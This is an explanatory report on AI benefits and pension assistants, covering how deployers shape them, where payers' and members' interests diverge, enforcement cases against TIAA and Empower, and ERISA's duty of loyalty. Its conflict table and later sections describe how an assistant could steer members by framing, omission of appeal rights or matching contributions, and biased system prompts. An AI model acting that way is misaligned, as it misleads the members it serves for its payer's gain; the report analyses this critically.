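# Whose interests a benefits or pension assistant should serve when payer and member disagree

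## What are these assistants, and who stands behind them?

A benefits or pension assistant is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language about a person's pension, retirement savings, health cover or other workplace benefits. Vanguard (2024), an American investment firm, reports that its retirement-plan website has had a chatbot since 2021 that answers common questions and handles simple transactions such as paying off a loan. Newer assistants run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which generates a new reply to each message instead of choosing a scripted one. An employer, a pension fund or a financial firm usually pays for the assistant and decides how it works, but the employee who uses it bears the consequences of its answers.

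### What the plan leaves to the member

The person covered by a plan is its member (a "participant" in American law). The employer that sets up the plan and pays for some or all of it is the sponsor. Plans differ a good deal in how much the member decides.

A defined benefit pension pays an income for life under a formula, usually based on salary and years of service. At CalPERS, which runs pensions for California's public employees, the average retiree receives almost $3,800 a month, according to its chief executive, Frost (2025). If the fund's investments do badly, the employer generally has to make up the difference. Members of such schemes make few choices, but these are large and hard to undo. They decide when to start drawing the pension, whether to swap part of it for a lump sum and how much should continue to a surviving spouse. In some countries they can also give up the promised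 income and transfer its cash value elsewhere.

A defined contribution plan gives each member an account rather than a promised income. The member and often the employer pay in, and the amount the member ends up with depends on contributions, investment returns and fees. The American 401(k) is the best-known example. Foley & Lardner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and 401(k) Plan Fiduciary Implications* describes the usual arrangement, in which a committee, often with a paid adviser, picks a menu of investments and members choose from it. Many plans also have a default investment for people who don't choose. Members decide how much to save, where to invest it, whether to borrow against it, and how fast to spend it in old age. When they change jobs, they also decide whether to leave the money where it is or move it to an individual account, which is called a rollover.

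Employer health plans are mainly an American arrangement. The employer offers several insurance options and pays part of the premium, and employees pick one during a few weeks of "open enrolment" each year. A cheaper plan usually has a higher deductible, the amount the member must pay for care before the insurance starts paying. Some high-deductible plans allow a health savings account, which gives tax relief on money set aside for medical bills. To choose well, employees have to guess how ill their families will be next year, which many find difficult. In the survey behind The Hartford's *Amid Rising Cost Of Living, AI Emerging As Benefits Decision-Making Tool* (2026), 43% of American workers said they were never sure they were choosing the right benefits.

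### The parties

Sponsors rarely do all the work of a plan themselves. In the United States, a plan administrator, often the employer, is legally responsible for running the plan, while British and Australian pension schemes have trustees. The administrator or trustees commonly hire a recordkeeper, a firm that keeps members' accounts and runs the website and call centre. The recordkeeper may also sell investments. An assistant adds up to two more companies, a vendor that builds it and a model developer that trains its language model.

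These roles combine in different ways. *Edelman Financial Engines brings fiduciary advice to small business plans* (Almazora, 2026) describes an arrangement for small American employers in which the payroll company ADP keeps the accounts and the advice firm Edelman Financial Engines chooses the investments and advises the members, all for a single fee. Alight, which administers benefits for large employers, has announced that it is building IBM's watsonx AI products into its platform. Candidly, a financial technology company, makes a chat assistant named Cait. *Candidly adds AI agents for Trump Accounts, workplace benefits* (Cohen, 2026) lists Vanguard, Empower and TIAA, all large retirement-plan providers, among the company's distribution partners. Candidly also planned versions that carry other companies' branding, so the logo on the screen may not belong to the firm that built the assistant.

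In this report, the payer is whoever pays for the assistant, whether a sponsor, plan, recordkeeper or advice firm. The deployer is the organisation that offers the assistant to members and writes its instructions. The payer and deployer are often, but not always, the same organisation.

A fiduciary is someone legally required to act for another person's benefit in a matter entrusted to them. Pension trustees are fiduciaries, and so are the people who run a 401(k) under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most private employers' pension and health plans in the United States.

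A conflict of interest arises when someone whose job is to serve another person also stands to gain from a choice that may be worse for that person. A recordkeeper has one if it advises a member on where to move savings and also sells one of the options, even if its advice is good.

### From question to answer

*How pension scheme members use generative AI chatbots*, by Joy and Payne, gives the fullest public account of how such an assistant works. It describes PensionsChat, which Ford launched in 2024 for members of its British pension schemes. The account is detailed, but it comes from insiders, since Payne works for Ford and Joy worked for Quietroom, Ford's partner on the report.

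A member who wants to know how to increase their contributions opens PensionsChat on the company intranet or the employee app. A welcome message explains that they are talking to a chatbot, that they should not rely on it for important decisions, and that they should check its sources. Then they type the question. The wording is the only part of the process that the member controls, and most members write little. Half of all questions were nine words or fewer.

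Before the model processes the question, it receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer writes and the member normally does not see. Ford's prompt requires the model to be polite, keep answers concise and never make up information or citations. If the model cannot find an answer, it must give a prewritten reply about where to go for help.

The system next searches a collection of Ford's internal documents for passages close in meaning to the question. The collection contains scheme booklets, intranet pages, frequently asked questions, and guidelines on the boundary in British regulation between guidance, which explains a person's options, and advice, which recommends one. Ford chooses the documents in this collection, which gives it as much influence over the answers as the prompt does. An option missing from the documents is unlikely to appear in the reply.

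The language model then generates an answer from the question, the instructions and the retrieved passages. The model developer influences this step because its training determines how closely the model follows instructions and what it does when they conflict with the user's interest. Afterwards, Ford reviews conversations and adjusts the documents and the assistant's behaviour. Joy and Payne found that PensionsChat could answer more than 90% of the questions it received, but this figure is based on their own judgement of quality, not a count of correct answers.

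PensionsChat relies on members to say which scheme they belong to, and when they haven't, it has sometimes answered as though they belonged to a particular one. Other assistants avoid this by drawing on personal records. The Alight Assistant uses the employee's current coverage, their available options and the exact page on their screen, according to Alight's *What 55,000 employee questions reveal about benefits decision support*. Sofia, an assistant from the benefits technology company Businessolver, also combines plan rules with insurance claims data and the member's earlier conversations. Whoever holds these records controls whether an assistant can use them. Businessolver (2026) also advertises that its clients, the employers, have real-time access to members' call and chat transcripts, which an employee asking Sofia about cover for a psychiatric condition may not expect.

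Some designs add a separate calculator. In the Australian company InvestStream's design, the calculator works out retirement projections and the language model only conducts the conversation, according to FinTech Australia's *Fintech InvestStream partners with first fund client*. This guards against the model's arithmetic mistakes, but the company's actuaries and its client still choose the calculator's assumptions.

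### Four kinds of assistant

Vanguard AI Assistant is a recordkeeper's chatbot built for people nearing retirement. Members can ask how long their money will last, and it answers with projections from Vanguard's planning tool, according to Vanguard's *Support for the retirement journey*. It also recommends, in the everyday sense of the word, changes to saving and spending and next steps such as setting up regular payments from the account. Vanguard pitches the assistant to employers as part of its retirement-plan service and does not name a separate payer. Recordkeeping costs in American plans generally fall on the employer, on members' accounts or on both, so members may be paying for the assistant indirectly.

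Other recordkeepers' assistants go further and help carry out transactions. Transamerica's Pearl helps members move savings from other retirement accounts into Transamerica. Transamerica (2026) says these transfers used to take weeks and now take days. Fidelity has taken a more cautious approach with Freya, which it scheduled for its British workplace members from July 2026. Freya answers questions, and Fidelity plans to connect it to members' account data later, with their consent.

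**Benefits-enrolment guides** help employees choose among health plans and other benefits. The Alight Assistant is part of a platform that Alight provides to employers, so the employer is the payer. It explains and compares options and helps employees complete enrolment tasks. Alight introduced it as a limited pilot for the 2025 enrolment season and planned a general release for 2026 (Alight, 2025). ALEX, from the company Jellyvision, recommends the plan it rates best. It uses claims data from similar people to predict how many doctor visits and prescriptions an employee will need, then estimates the cost under each plan.

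Vendors are fairly open about wanting to influence employees' choices. In *From Insight to Impact* (2025), Businessolver promises employers "best-fit steerage" and reports that employees who use its decision tool are 129% more likely to open a health savings account when eligible. Some of that gap may reflect existing differences between employees who use the tool and those who don't.

Aimee, a workplace money coach from the company Financial Finesse, covers debt and budgeting as well as benefits. Its answers come only from material written by the company's human coaches and from the employee's own benefits documents, according to Financial Finesse's *Meet Aimee*. It draws up an action plan, sends reminders and passes people to a human coach when needed. Aimee is best classed as an assistant that recommends. Although the marketing copy says that it "acts", the copy describes a list of steps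 with links, which the employee still has to carry out.

Financial Finesse says that all its revenue comes from services paid for by employers and that it sells no financial products. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, a stake in which investment the employee buys. The arrangement is a little more complicated when a recordkeeper provides the coach. PLANADVISER reported that Ascensus, a recordkeeper, has made Aimee available to every member of its retirement plans, and Financial Finesse says other recordkeepers have been able to embed Aimee in their own sites since 2026. Who pays for the assistant can therefore differ between workplaces.

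**Pension schemes' own assistants.** PensionsChat is the clearest case. Ford sponsors the schemes and built the assistant, so it is the deployer and, it seems, the payer. Ford designed the assistant only to inform, which keeps it on the guidance side of the British boundary between guidance and advice. AustralianSuper, a large Australian pension fund, is going beyond information. Its *New online advice platform for Australia’s largest super fund* (2026) announced a service, open in stages to 3.6 million members, that will make personalised recommendations and let members act on them. The fund does not describe the service as AI. A separate legal entity, AustralianSuper Advice, will give the advice, and an outside firm is helping to build the technology.

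### How many people use them, and how far they rely on them

Figures for deployed assistants come mostly from the companies that sell them, and they count different things. Alight reports that 8.5 million people used AI chatbots on its platform during the 2025 enrolment period, but its new generative assistant received only about 55,000 questions, so nearly all of those people must have used other chatbots. PensionsChat handles between 200 and 350 conversations a month. Freya had passed 50,000 conversations by mid-2026, all with Fidelity's retail investors rather than workplace members. In a survey by the consulting firm WTW, cited by WorldatWork, 20% of employers used AI in benefits and 72% planned to start within two years.

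Many members ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT without waiting for their employer. A January 2026 survey by LIMRA, an insurance research body, found that 25% of American employees used ChatGPT or Copilot to learn about their benefits, LOMA reports. The Hartford found that 17% of workers used AI to help with benefits decisions during open enrolment, and more than half of those users belonged to Generation Z. A Prudential study put use of AI for benefits guidance at 24%, according to HRD's *Employees use AI for benefits guidance but don't trust it yet*, but that figure does not separate employers' tools from public ones. In Britain, almost 40% of adults had used AI for future financial planning within a year, according to a Lloyds Banking Group finding quoted in The Pensions Regulator's *AI plan* (2026).

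There is less evidence about how much people rely on these assistants than about how many use them. AustralianSuper's *Australians test AI for money matters, but trust remains the deciding factor* (2026) reports a survey of 1,009 people, 17% of whom used AI for financial decisions. A quarter of those users had acted on AI output without checking any other source, while 54% cross-checked it and 32% consulted a professional. The survey covered AI tools in general. HRTech Edge's *Nayya Report Warns Generic AI Is Misguiding Employee Benefits Decisions* describes a finding by Nayya, a benefits technology company, that more than one in four employees who acted on incorrect AI guidance about benefits faced unexpected healthcare costs. Nayya sells an alternative to general chatbots, so it has a reason to publicise that number.

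The evidence on deployed assistants is only indirect. At one of Alight's pilot clients, the share of online sessions that ended in a phone call fell from 39% to 6%. Alight presents this as a success, and it may well be one, but it also means that many more employees got their last answer from the assistant. Satisfaction scores are little help in judging those answers. Alight reports 86% approval, but at Ford users rated only 3.6% of 2,700 conversations, and most of the ratings seem to have come from technical staff testing the system. In Ford's records, Joy and Payne found that the longer a question was, the more likely the member was describing personal circumstances and asking what to do.

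## Where do the payer's interests part from the member's?

An assistant's advice to a member can be worth a good deal of money to the organisation that pays for the assistant. The assistant can steer the member, meaning shift their choice toward the payer's interest, without saying anything false. It can do this through what it recommends, how it frames the options, what it leaves out and when it raises a subject. The table covers the main decisions in which a payer has a stake. The right-hand column lists possibilities, not findings about any product.

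| Decision | Who gains from steering | What the member can lose | How an assistant could tilt the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollover or managed account | Recordkeeper or advice firm, through higher fees | Part of the account's growth | Present the firm's own account as the natural next step |
| Choice of funds | Recordkeeper that also sells funds | Investment returns | Stay silent about a weak in-house fund |
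| Lump-sum offer | Sponsor, which sheds a pension liability | Income for life, and often a survivor's pension | Show the cash figure first and the lost income later |
| Enrolment and matching | Sponsor, which contributes less | The employer's contributions | Quote the default saving rate without mentioning the match |
| Health-plan choice | Sponsor or insurer | Protection in a year of high medical bills | Rank plans by the deduction from each pay cheque |
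| Appeal against a refused claim | Insurer, or an employer that pays claims itself | Payment for treatment | Explain the refusal and leave out the right to appeal |
| Transfer out | Fund or recordkeeper that keeps the assets | A cheaper or more suitable account | Add warnings and extra steps |
| Closing a query | Administrator, through lower staff costs | Help with the underlying problem | Answer the literal question and end the conversation |

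### What a rollover can cost

An American who leaves a job can usually keep their savings in the old plan, move them to a new employer's plan or an individual retirement account (IRA), or take the cash. Some IRAs are managed accounts, in which a firm chooses the investments and charges a percentage of the balance every year. A recordkeeper that sells managed accounts can therefore earn much more from a member who moves their savings into one than from a member who stays in the old plan.

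The percentages look small, but they compound. If B is the starting balance, r the yearly return before fees, f the yearly fee and n the number of years, then:

final balance = B(1 + r − f)^n

If a member leaves $200,000 invested for 20 years at 5% a year before fees, an annual fee of 0.3% leaves them with 200,000 × 1.047^20, or about $501,000. A fee of 1.1% leaves them with 200,000 × 1.039^20, or about $430,000, which is $71,000 less. Roughly $46,000 of that difference is extra fees, and the rest is growth the member would have earned on the money. In the first year the difference in fees is only $1,600, and the firm deducts it from the account, so the member never gets a bill.

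The example assumes that both accounts hold equally good investments. A managed account would make up for its higher fee if it raised the member's return by 0.8 percentage points a year, which it might do for someone who would otherwise leave everything in cash or sell in a panic when markets fall. Whether the move is a good idea therefore depends on the member, but the firm earns the higher fee either way.

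### TIAA's managed accounts

TIAA is a large American recordkeeper whose plans cover about 5 million people, mainly at universities, hospitals and other non-profits. In July 2021, one of its subsidiaries agreed to pay $97 million to settle cases brought by the New York attorney general and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms. The SEC (2021) announced that all of the money would go to affected investors. It published its findings in *In the Matter of TIAA-CREF Individual & Institutional Services, LLC* (2021), and the subsidiary neither admitted nor denied them.

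In the 2000s, members who left their jobs were increasingly moving their savings from TIAA to other firms. TIAA began offering managed accounts in 2004, partly to keep that money. Its programme, Portfolio Advisor, charged between 0.75% and 1.15% a year for most of the period the SEC examined (2013 to March 2018). Members who stayed in their employer's plan paid no such fee, although members paid the costs of the underlying funds either way.

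TIAA's written policy required its advisers to explain all the options, including staying in the plan, but its pay system encouraged them to recommend Portfolio Advisor, a managed account. A typical adviser's bonus was 60% of base salary, and one part of the bonus scheme paid up to 16 times as much for managed accounts as for certain other products. Trainers taught advisers to look for a client's "pain points", "create pain" by exposing financial weaknesses, and then offer a managed account as the solution. Some managers told advisers to promote managed accounts to every client, and training materials in several regions included instructions not to mention fees.

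In 2014, an internal compliance report warned that the firm could not claim its advisers were "product neutral". The firm did not act on the findings at the time, and advisers kept describing their advice as "objective". By March 2018, the firm had opened more than 18,000 Portfolio Advisor accounts with rollover money, and yearly revenue from those assets had risen from $2.6 million to $54 million.

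The $97 million consisted of about $74 million in gains the firm had to give up, $14 million in interest and a $9 million penalty. TIAA (2021) said the payment included a refund of part of the affected clients' fees, and pointed out that it had started changing its training, disclosures and adviser pay before the investigations began. The settlement is good evidence that clients paid more under a conflict the firm had not properly explained, but weaker evidence about how many would have ended up richer in their old plan, because the refunds were based on fees, not investment results.

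Other recordkeepers have had similar problems. In *In the Matter of Empower Advisory Group, LLC* (2025), the SEC found that Empower had set some advisers targets for how much money they enrolled in managed accounts. These targets made up 25% to 35% of the advisers' yearly performance goals. Some advisers discussed only the managed account with members, and some even said that enrolment would not affect their pay. Two Empower companies agreed to pay almost $6 million, again without admitting or denying the findings. The members were in government plans and their savings stayed there, so this conflict can arise without a rollover. On the same day, the SEC (2025) announced a settlement with Vanguard Advisers over its disclosure of conflicts when it recommended a managed account programme.

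Empower has since dropped the targets and introduced an algorithmic tool to help members judge whether the managed account is worth paying for. The adviser's bonus no longer influences the decision, but Empower still collects the fee when a member enrols.

TIAA influenced its advisers through pay, training and regular sales calls. An AI assistant has no salary or bonus, but a deployer could get a similar result by adding a sentence to its system prompt or by leaving the option of staying in the plan out of its documents.

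### Raymond James and TIFIN @Work

A payer can also gain from an assistant that gives no investment advice. Raymond James, an American wealth-management firm, offers employers an assistant called Workplace Connect through some of its financial advisers. TIFIN @Work, an independent technology provider, built it. Almazora (2026), in *Raymond James workplace AI platform targets 401(k) advice gap*, describes how it works. The platform combines an employee's benefits and financial goals with any outside accounts the employee chooses to link. A coordinating AI system sends each question to an agent that specialises in benefits, retirement, tax or another topic, and that agent explains the options and suggests next steps. Employees who want more help can contact a Raymond James adviser through the app.

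The employer pays Raymond James a technology access fee, and Raymond James pays TIFIN a fixed fee to license the platform, according to Raymond James' *TIFIN @Work Referral Relationship Disclosure*. An employee who becomes a Raymond James client also pays that firm for its services. The licence fee does not affect what the client pays.

Raymond James advisers also get signals that flag employees who may be ready for a broader financial conversation. Employers get a quarterly report from their adviser on how workers use the platform, which benefits they use and what they ask about most often.

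Because the licence fee is fixed, TIFIN earns no commission when an employee becomes a client, which removes its most direct reason to push someone who is hesitating. Raymond James still acknowledges a conflict of interest, because the arrangement gives TIFIN an incentive to refer employees to Raymond James rather than to advisers that have no similar agreement with TIFIN. TIFIN presumably also wants Raymond James to renew the licence, which is more likely if the platform brings in clients. The fixed fee does not change Raymond James's own incentive, since the firm earns more whenever an employee signs up for its paid services.

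TIFIN is more direct when it markets the platform to advisers in general. Its *AI has arrived for workplace advisors* promises to identify "high-value participants ready for wealth management" and to provide a "direct pathway to convert them into advised accounts". An executive at Franklin Templeton, the platform's first major distribution partner, recommended it to advisers "looking to expand their practice beyond retirement accounts". Raymond James's version may work differently, but the people most valuable to an adviser are often not those who most need advice. An employee with $400,000 in a cheap, well-run plan is an attractive prospect but may have little reason to move. A colleague with $3,000 in savings and a large credit-card debt may need help urgently but would bring in almost no revenue.

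Some employees will benefit from the introduction. Almazora cites research by the market research firm Cerulli, which found that 63% of active 401(k) members don't use a financial adviser. The commercial value to advisers is less clear. In a study by FUSE Research Network, 62% of advisers turned at least 6% of the plan members they served into long-term wealth clients, while Cerulli and Morningstar found that only 10.2% of an average adviser's wealth clients came from a workplace plan. The second figure suggests that advisers still have a lot of business to gain from a tool that finds them prospects.

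### Funds on the menu

A conflict can affect a member's choices before the member asks anything. Fund companies often keep a 401(k) plan's records and help the employer choose its menu of funds, and they earn management fees when their own funds are on it. In *It Pays to Set the Menu*, Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2015) examined whether fund companies favour their own funds, using the menus of 2,494 American plans from 1998 to 2009. The same fund often appeared both on menus run by its own company and on menus run by other companies, so they could compare how the two kinds of plan treated it.

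The biggest difference was in how plans treated bad funds. Among funds whose returns over the previous three years were in the bottom tenth of their category, plans removed 25.5% of those belonging to outside companies each year, but only 13.7% of those belonging to the company acting as the plan's trustee. Among funds in the top tenth, plans removed about 15% of both groups.

In the year after a plan kept them, the worst in-house funds trailed comparable investments by almost 4% after adjustment for risk and style, or about $2,000 on a balance of $50,000. These returns don't support the explanation that fund companies kept the funds because they had good reason to expect a recovery.

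Members did little to protect themselves. *Are 401(k) Investment Menus Set Solely for Plan Participants?* (2015), a shorter account of the research, reports that in-house funds attracted 27% more new money than outside funds. The difference fell to 8% without the money that moved because of menu changes, so most of it came from menu decisions rather than members' preferences. Members were also slow to move money out of weak funds.

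The data are old and cover only plans that offered the employer's own shares as an investment. In-house funds also had lower fees on average, partly because more of them were simple products such as index funds. A menu with many in-house funds is therefore not necessarily bad, and the harm came from keeping the ones that performed poorly.

Employers can also have a stake in this, because, as Pool and colleagues point out, they may be able to pay less for administration if they let the provider favour its own funds. An assistant can recommend only funds on the menu, but it could tell members when a fund has done badly for three years and the menu has a better one. A recordkeeper that manages the weak fund has a reason not to build that feature.

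### Decisions that cost the sponsor money

Sponsors spend less when members claim fewer of their benefits. Suppose an employer adds 50 cents for every dollar an employee saves, up to 6% of pay. An employee earning $60,000 receives $1,800 a year from the employer by saving 6%, but $900 by saving 3%. If an employee saving 3% asks the assistant whether that is a normal amount, "yes" may be accurate, but it omits the additional $900 a year the employer would contribute if the employee saved 6%.

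The payer's and the member's interests can also differ over when an employee leaves. In many plans, employees fully own the employer's contributions only after a certain number of years. An employee who resigns a few weeks before that date may lose thousands of dollars, and some American plans let the employer use the forfeited money to reduce its later contributions. If an employee asks how to resign shortly before the date, a helpful assistant would mention it without being asked.

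Employers also have reasons to want high enrolment. A good pension helps them keep staff, and American tax rules can limit how much highly paid employees may save if lower-paid colleagues save too little. An employer's interest in saving money on matching contributions may therefore be weak, or may not affect its instructions to the assistant.

The incentive is often stronger with a lump-sum offer. A member of a defined benefit scheme who accepts a lump sum instead of a pension takes over from the employer the risk of living to 100 and the risk of poor investment returns. The offer can still suit someone who is seriously ill and has no dependants, so an assistant that always argued against it would serve some members badly.

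### Health plans and refused claims

Many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Others buy insurance that pays the claims. Either way, a high deductible moves some of the cost to the member. A healthy 25-year-old may save money with such a plan, while a parent whose child needs surgery may face a large bill.

This makes vendors' results hard to interpret. Businessolver's promise of "best-fit steerage" could describe a recommendation that is best for the employee, cheapest for the employer, or both. A rise in health savings account enrollment is consistent with all three. Telling them apart would require comparing the recommendations with employees' later medical bills.

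A refused claim creates a sharper conflict because the payer saves the full amount if the member gives up. Members of health plans covered by ERISA generally have at least 180 days to appeal. If an assistant explains accurately and politely why the plan refused to pay for a scan but doesn't mention the appeal, the member might miss the deadline.

### Transfers out and quick answers

Firms that charge a percentage of assets lose income when a member moves their savings elsewhere. Empower's 2021 disclosures listed the amount of customer assets retained as one factor in its representatives' bonuses. An assistant could also help retain assets by making transfers out slower or more alarming than transfers in. Transamerica advertises how quickly Pearl brings money in. Comparing that with the time and number of steps needed to move money out would show whether members get the same help in both directions.

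Some obstacles to pension transfers protect members, however. Transfers attract fraudsters, and a member who gives up a guaranteed income usually can't get it back. A warning about these risks may be good for the member even though it also helps the fund keep the money.

Administrators have a different incentive, to spend less on answering questions. Empower listed "call efficiency" among the factors in its representatives' pay, and Alight presents the fall in calls at its pilot client as a success. Members usually want a fast answer too, but the two interests differ when a simple question hides a serious problem. Someone who asks for the withdrawal form may be about to incur a large tax bill to clear a small debt, and a conversation long enough to discover this would cost the administrator more.

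### Shared interests and conflicts between members

On many questions, the payer gains nothing from a bad answer. Telling a member the wrong arrival date for a contribution leads to a complaint and another call. A recordkeeper paid a percentage of assets earns more when members save more, which is often good for the members too. Employers that pay medical claims and their employees both save money when employees choose an equally effective generic drug. In all these cases, an assistant can follow the payer's wishes without harming the member.

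Members' interests can also conflict with each other, even when the payer has no stake. If an assistant helps each healthy employee find the cheapest health plan, the more generous plan may be left with mostly sick members, and its premiums will rise. If the assistant helps someone get the plan to pay for treatment it doesn't cover, everyone's contributions may rise, so a refusal sometimes protects other members' money.

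Defined benefit schemes face the same problem when members transfer out. If a scheme has only 80% of the money it needs and pays a departing member the full value of their pension, it has less left for each person who stays. Trustees can sometimes reduce transfer payments for this reason. An assistant that urged a member to leave before the reduction took effect would serve that member at the expense of the others.

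## What does a duty of loyalty require of those who run a plan?

The people who run a plan owe its members a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests or a third party's ahead of the members'. Members can sue these people, but not a piece of software, for disloyalty. The duty comes from the law of trusts, under which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. Courts and legislatures have adapted it to pensions, where a trustee may also be a senior manager of the company that pays the contributions.

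### Sole interest or best interest

The traditional duty of loyalty, known as the sole-interest rule, requires a trustee to act solely in the beneficiaries' interest and to avoid any transaction in which the trustee's own interest might conflict with theirs. Leslie (2010), in *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves*, gives the example of an accountant who serves as a trustee and hires his own firm to prepare the trust's tax returns at its usual rate. The beneficiaries can keep the arrangement if they like it. They can also take him to court and win without showing that they lost anything, and the court may make him repay the fees even if they matched the market rate. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule because once the court finds a conflict, it does not ask whether the deal was fair.

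A trustee with a conflict of interest can avoid liability by first getting permission from the beneficiaries, after full disclosure, or from a court. The person who sets up the trust can also authorise the conflict.

Langbein (2005) argues in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* that the duty often hurts the people it is supposed to protect. In one case he discusses, an Illinois landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, who was already renting her farmland, renewed his own lease for the year because good tenants were hard to find at short notice. He had told two of the beneficiaries, and the trust lost nothing, but the court still made him hand over the profit from his crop. A trustee who wanted to be safe would have left the land empty. In a New York case, an executor persuaded his colleagues to turn down an offer for a property while he looked for a better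 one, and promised to buy it himself at the same price if he failed. He found no better offer and bought the property. Years later a court undid the sale, although the judge had no doubt that it was fair.

Langbein traces the strictness of the rule to the weaknesses of the English Court of Chancery, which settled it in the early nineteenth century. Chancery took evidence through written questions that lawyers drafted in advance, and witnesses were never cross-examined. Judges could not find out whether a trustee had cheated, so they banned conflicts of interest altogether. Modern courts can question witnesses and demand documents, and professional trustees keep detailed records.

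He would therefore replace the sole-interest rule with a best-interest rule. A court would still presume that a conflicted transaction was disloyal, but the trustee could defend it by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. The change is smaller than it sounds, because legislatures and courts have already exempted many common conflicts, such as paying trustees and letting banks invest trust money in their own funds. A uniform American act quoted by JD Supra already sets a similar standard for people who act under a power of attorney.

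Leslie answered John Langbein in the William & Mary Law Review (2005) with *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*. Her 2010 article explains why the rule should be strict. Beneficiaries often can't tell whether a trustee is treating them well, and they usually can't leave. There is also no share price that falls when a trustee behaves badly. If the law bans conflicts unless someone approves them in advance, the trustee has to reveal the conflict and justify the deal before any money moves. This matters even for honest trustees, who can miss a conflict or persuade themselves that a deal that suits them is good for everyone.

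Boxx (2006), in *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries*, thinks the choice of rule makes less difference to professional trustees, because a cautious bank would dislike having to prove its loyalty almost as much as it dislikes a rule that allows no defence. She suggests making professional trustees easier to replace, which would give them a reason to listen to beneficiaries. This would do little for a member of a workplace plan, since the employer or the trustees choose the recordkeeper.

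An AI assistant strengthens one part of Langbein's argument because it can keep a complete record of what it told each member. But the payer often holds that record, and a transcript doesn't show the options the assistant never mentioned. Langbein's most sympathetic cases are one-off deals in which a trustee was trying to fix a bad situation, while a biased line in a system prompt can affect thousands of members, each of whom may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. For conflicts that a deployer could easily remove, Leslie has the better argument. Advance approval also suits software better than human advisers, since the deployer writes the instructions before the first conversation and an independent person could read them.

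Some conduct would be disloyal under either rule. Langbein says a trustee breaches the duty of loyalty by putting money into an in-house fund whose results and costs are persistently and materially worse than competitors', even where the law permits in-house funds. By the same reasoning, offering the poorly performing in-house funds that Pool and colleagues found on 401(k) menus may also be a breach.

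### What ERISA forbids

ERISA uses the language of the sole-interest rule. Section 404(a)(1)(A), whose official text appears in GovInfo's *Fiduciary duties*, requires a fiduciary to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries". The fiduciary's only aims must be to pay members their benefits and to cover the reasonable costs of running the plan. Section 403(c)(1) states that plan assets "shall never inure to the benefit of any employer", with a few exceptions that GovInfo also lists.

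Read literally, these words would make most workplace plans impossible. Employers offer pensions partly to help them hire and keep staff. ERISA also lets a company appoint its own officers as fiduciaries, which Langbein describes as a departure from ordinary trust law.

Section 406 adds specific bans, called prohibited transactions. Its first part restricts dealings between the plan and "parties in interest", a group that includes the employer and the firms that provide services to the plan. Its second part applies to fiduciaries themselves. According to the text on GovInfo, a fiduciary may not:

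- deal with the plan's assets in the fiduciary's own interest
- act in a transaction involving the plan for someone whose interests are adverse to those of the plan or its members
- take a personal payment from a party that is dealing with the plan, in connection with a transaction involving plan assets

Suppose a benefits manager chooses a recordkeeper whose service includes an AI assistant, and the recordkeeper pays the manager a consulting fee for choosing it. The manager has broken the third ban even if the assistant is the best on the market. Courts generally apply these bans without asking whether the plan lost money, so this part of ERISA works much like the "no further inquiry" rule.

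Without the exemptions in section 408, the bans would stop a plan from hiring almost anyone. The section allows loans to members on broadly equal terms, reasonable payment for necessary services, and investment advice from a certified computer model. The Department of Labor can grant other exemptions. Before it exempts anyone from the bans on self-dealing, it must offer a hearing and make findings on the record, according to GovInfo.

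In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), university employees complained that their plans had overpaid TIAA and Fidelity for recordkeeping. The Supreme Court held unanimously that employees don't have to show that no exemption applies, because a defendant who relies on a section 408 exemption has to plead and prove it. For transactions covered by an exemption, ERISA is therefore close to Langbein's proposal, although ERISA's conditions are more specific than "best interest".

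### An "eye single" to the members

*Donovan v. Bierwirth* (1982) is the leading case on what "solely" means for fiduciaries who also work for the employer. In 1981, LTV tried to take over the aircraft manufacturer Grumman by offering shareholders $45 a share. Grumman's board opposed the bid, and its chairman was a trustee of the company's pension plan. The trustees refused to sell the plan's Grumman shares and bought about 1.16 million more at roughly $38 each, which made the takeover harder. After a court blocked the bid, the share price fell.

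The Secretary of Labor sued. Judge Henry Friendly, writing for a federal appeals court, held that trustees may take an action that "incidentally benefits the corporation or, indeed, themselves", in words that Langbein quotes, if a careful and impartial investigation leads them reasonably to conclude that it is best for the members. But they must decide "with an eye single to the interests of the participants and beneficiaries". The Grumman trustees had not made such an investigation. They hadn't seriously considered getting independent advice or stepping aside, although their jobs at Grumman gave them strong reasons to oppose the bid.

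The plan later sold the shares at a profit, but that did not prove that the original decision was loyal or that members lost nothing by it. In 1985, the same court said the plan's earnings on the shares should be compared with what it would have earned if the money had been available for other investments.

Langbein treats *Bierwirth* as a sign that courts were already replacing the sole-interest test with a best-interest test. That is a fair reading of what the court allowed, but the case also shows how demanding a best-interest test can be. The trustees had to show that their process could have led them to reject the purchase, not just that they believed it was good for the plan.

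The same test applies to the cost savings that make assistants attractive. Administrators may choose an assistant that reduces calls if they have good evidence that members get accurate answers and can still reach a person when they need one. The saving is then incidental, which it would not be if they produced it by hiding the phone number.

### One employer, two hats

Under ERISA, an employer can decide whether to have a plan, how much to contribute and, within legal limits, whether to reduce future benefits. Under the two-hats doctrine, the employer acts for itself when it makes these decisions and as a fiduciary when it manages the plan or administers the benefits it has promised.

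The Supreme Court explained the duty of loyalty in *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000). Cynthia Herdrich's doctor found an inflamed mass in her abdomen but made her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a clinic more than 50 miles away. Her appendix burst during the wait. The clinic belonged to her health maintenance organisation (HMO), which provided medical care for a fixed fee. Physicians owned the HMO and received a share of its profits at the end of the year, so they gained when it spent less on care. Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice, and she also claimed that this arrangement broke ERISA's duty of loyalty.

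The court said that a fiduciary with two hats must "wear only one at a time", and must wear the fiduciary hat when making fiduciary decisions. A judge must therefore first ask whether the defendant was acting as a fiduciary, not whether the decision hurt the member. The court unanimously held that the HMO's doctors were not acting as ERISA fiduciaries when they made decisions that mixed medical treatment with coverage. Every HMO gains by limiting care, and the court did not believe Congress had meant to abolish HMOs through a general duty of loyalty.

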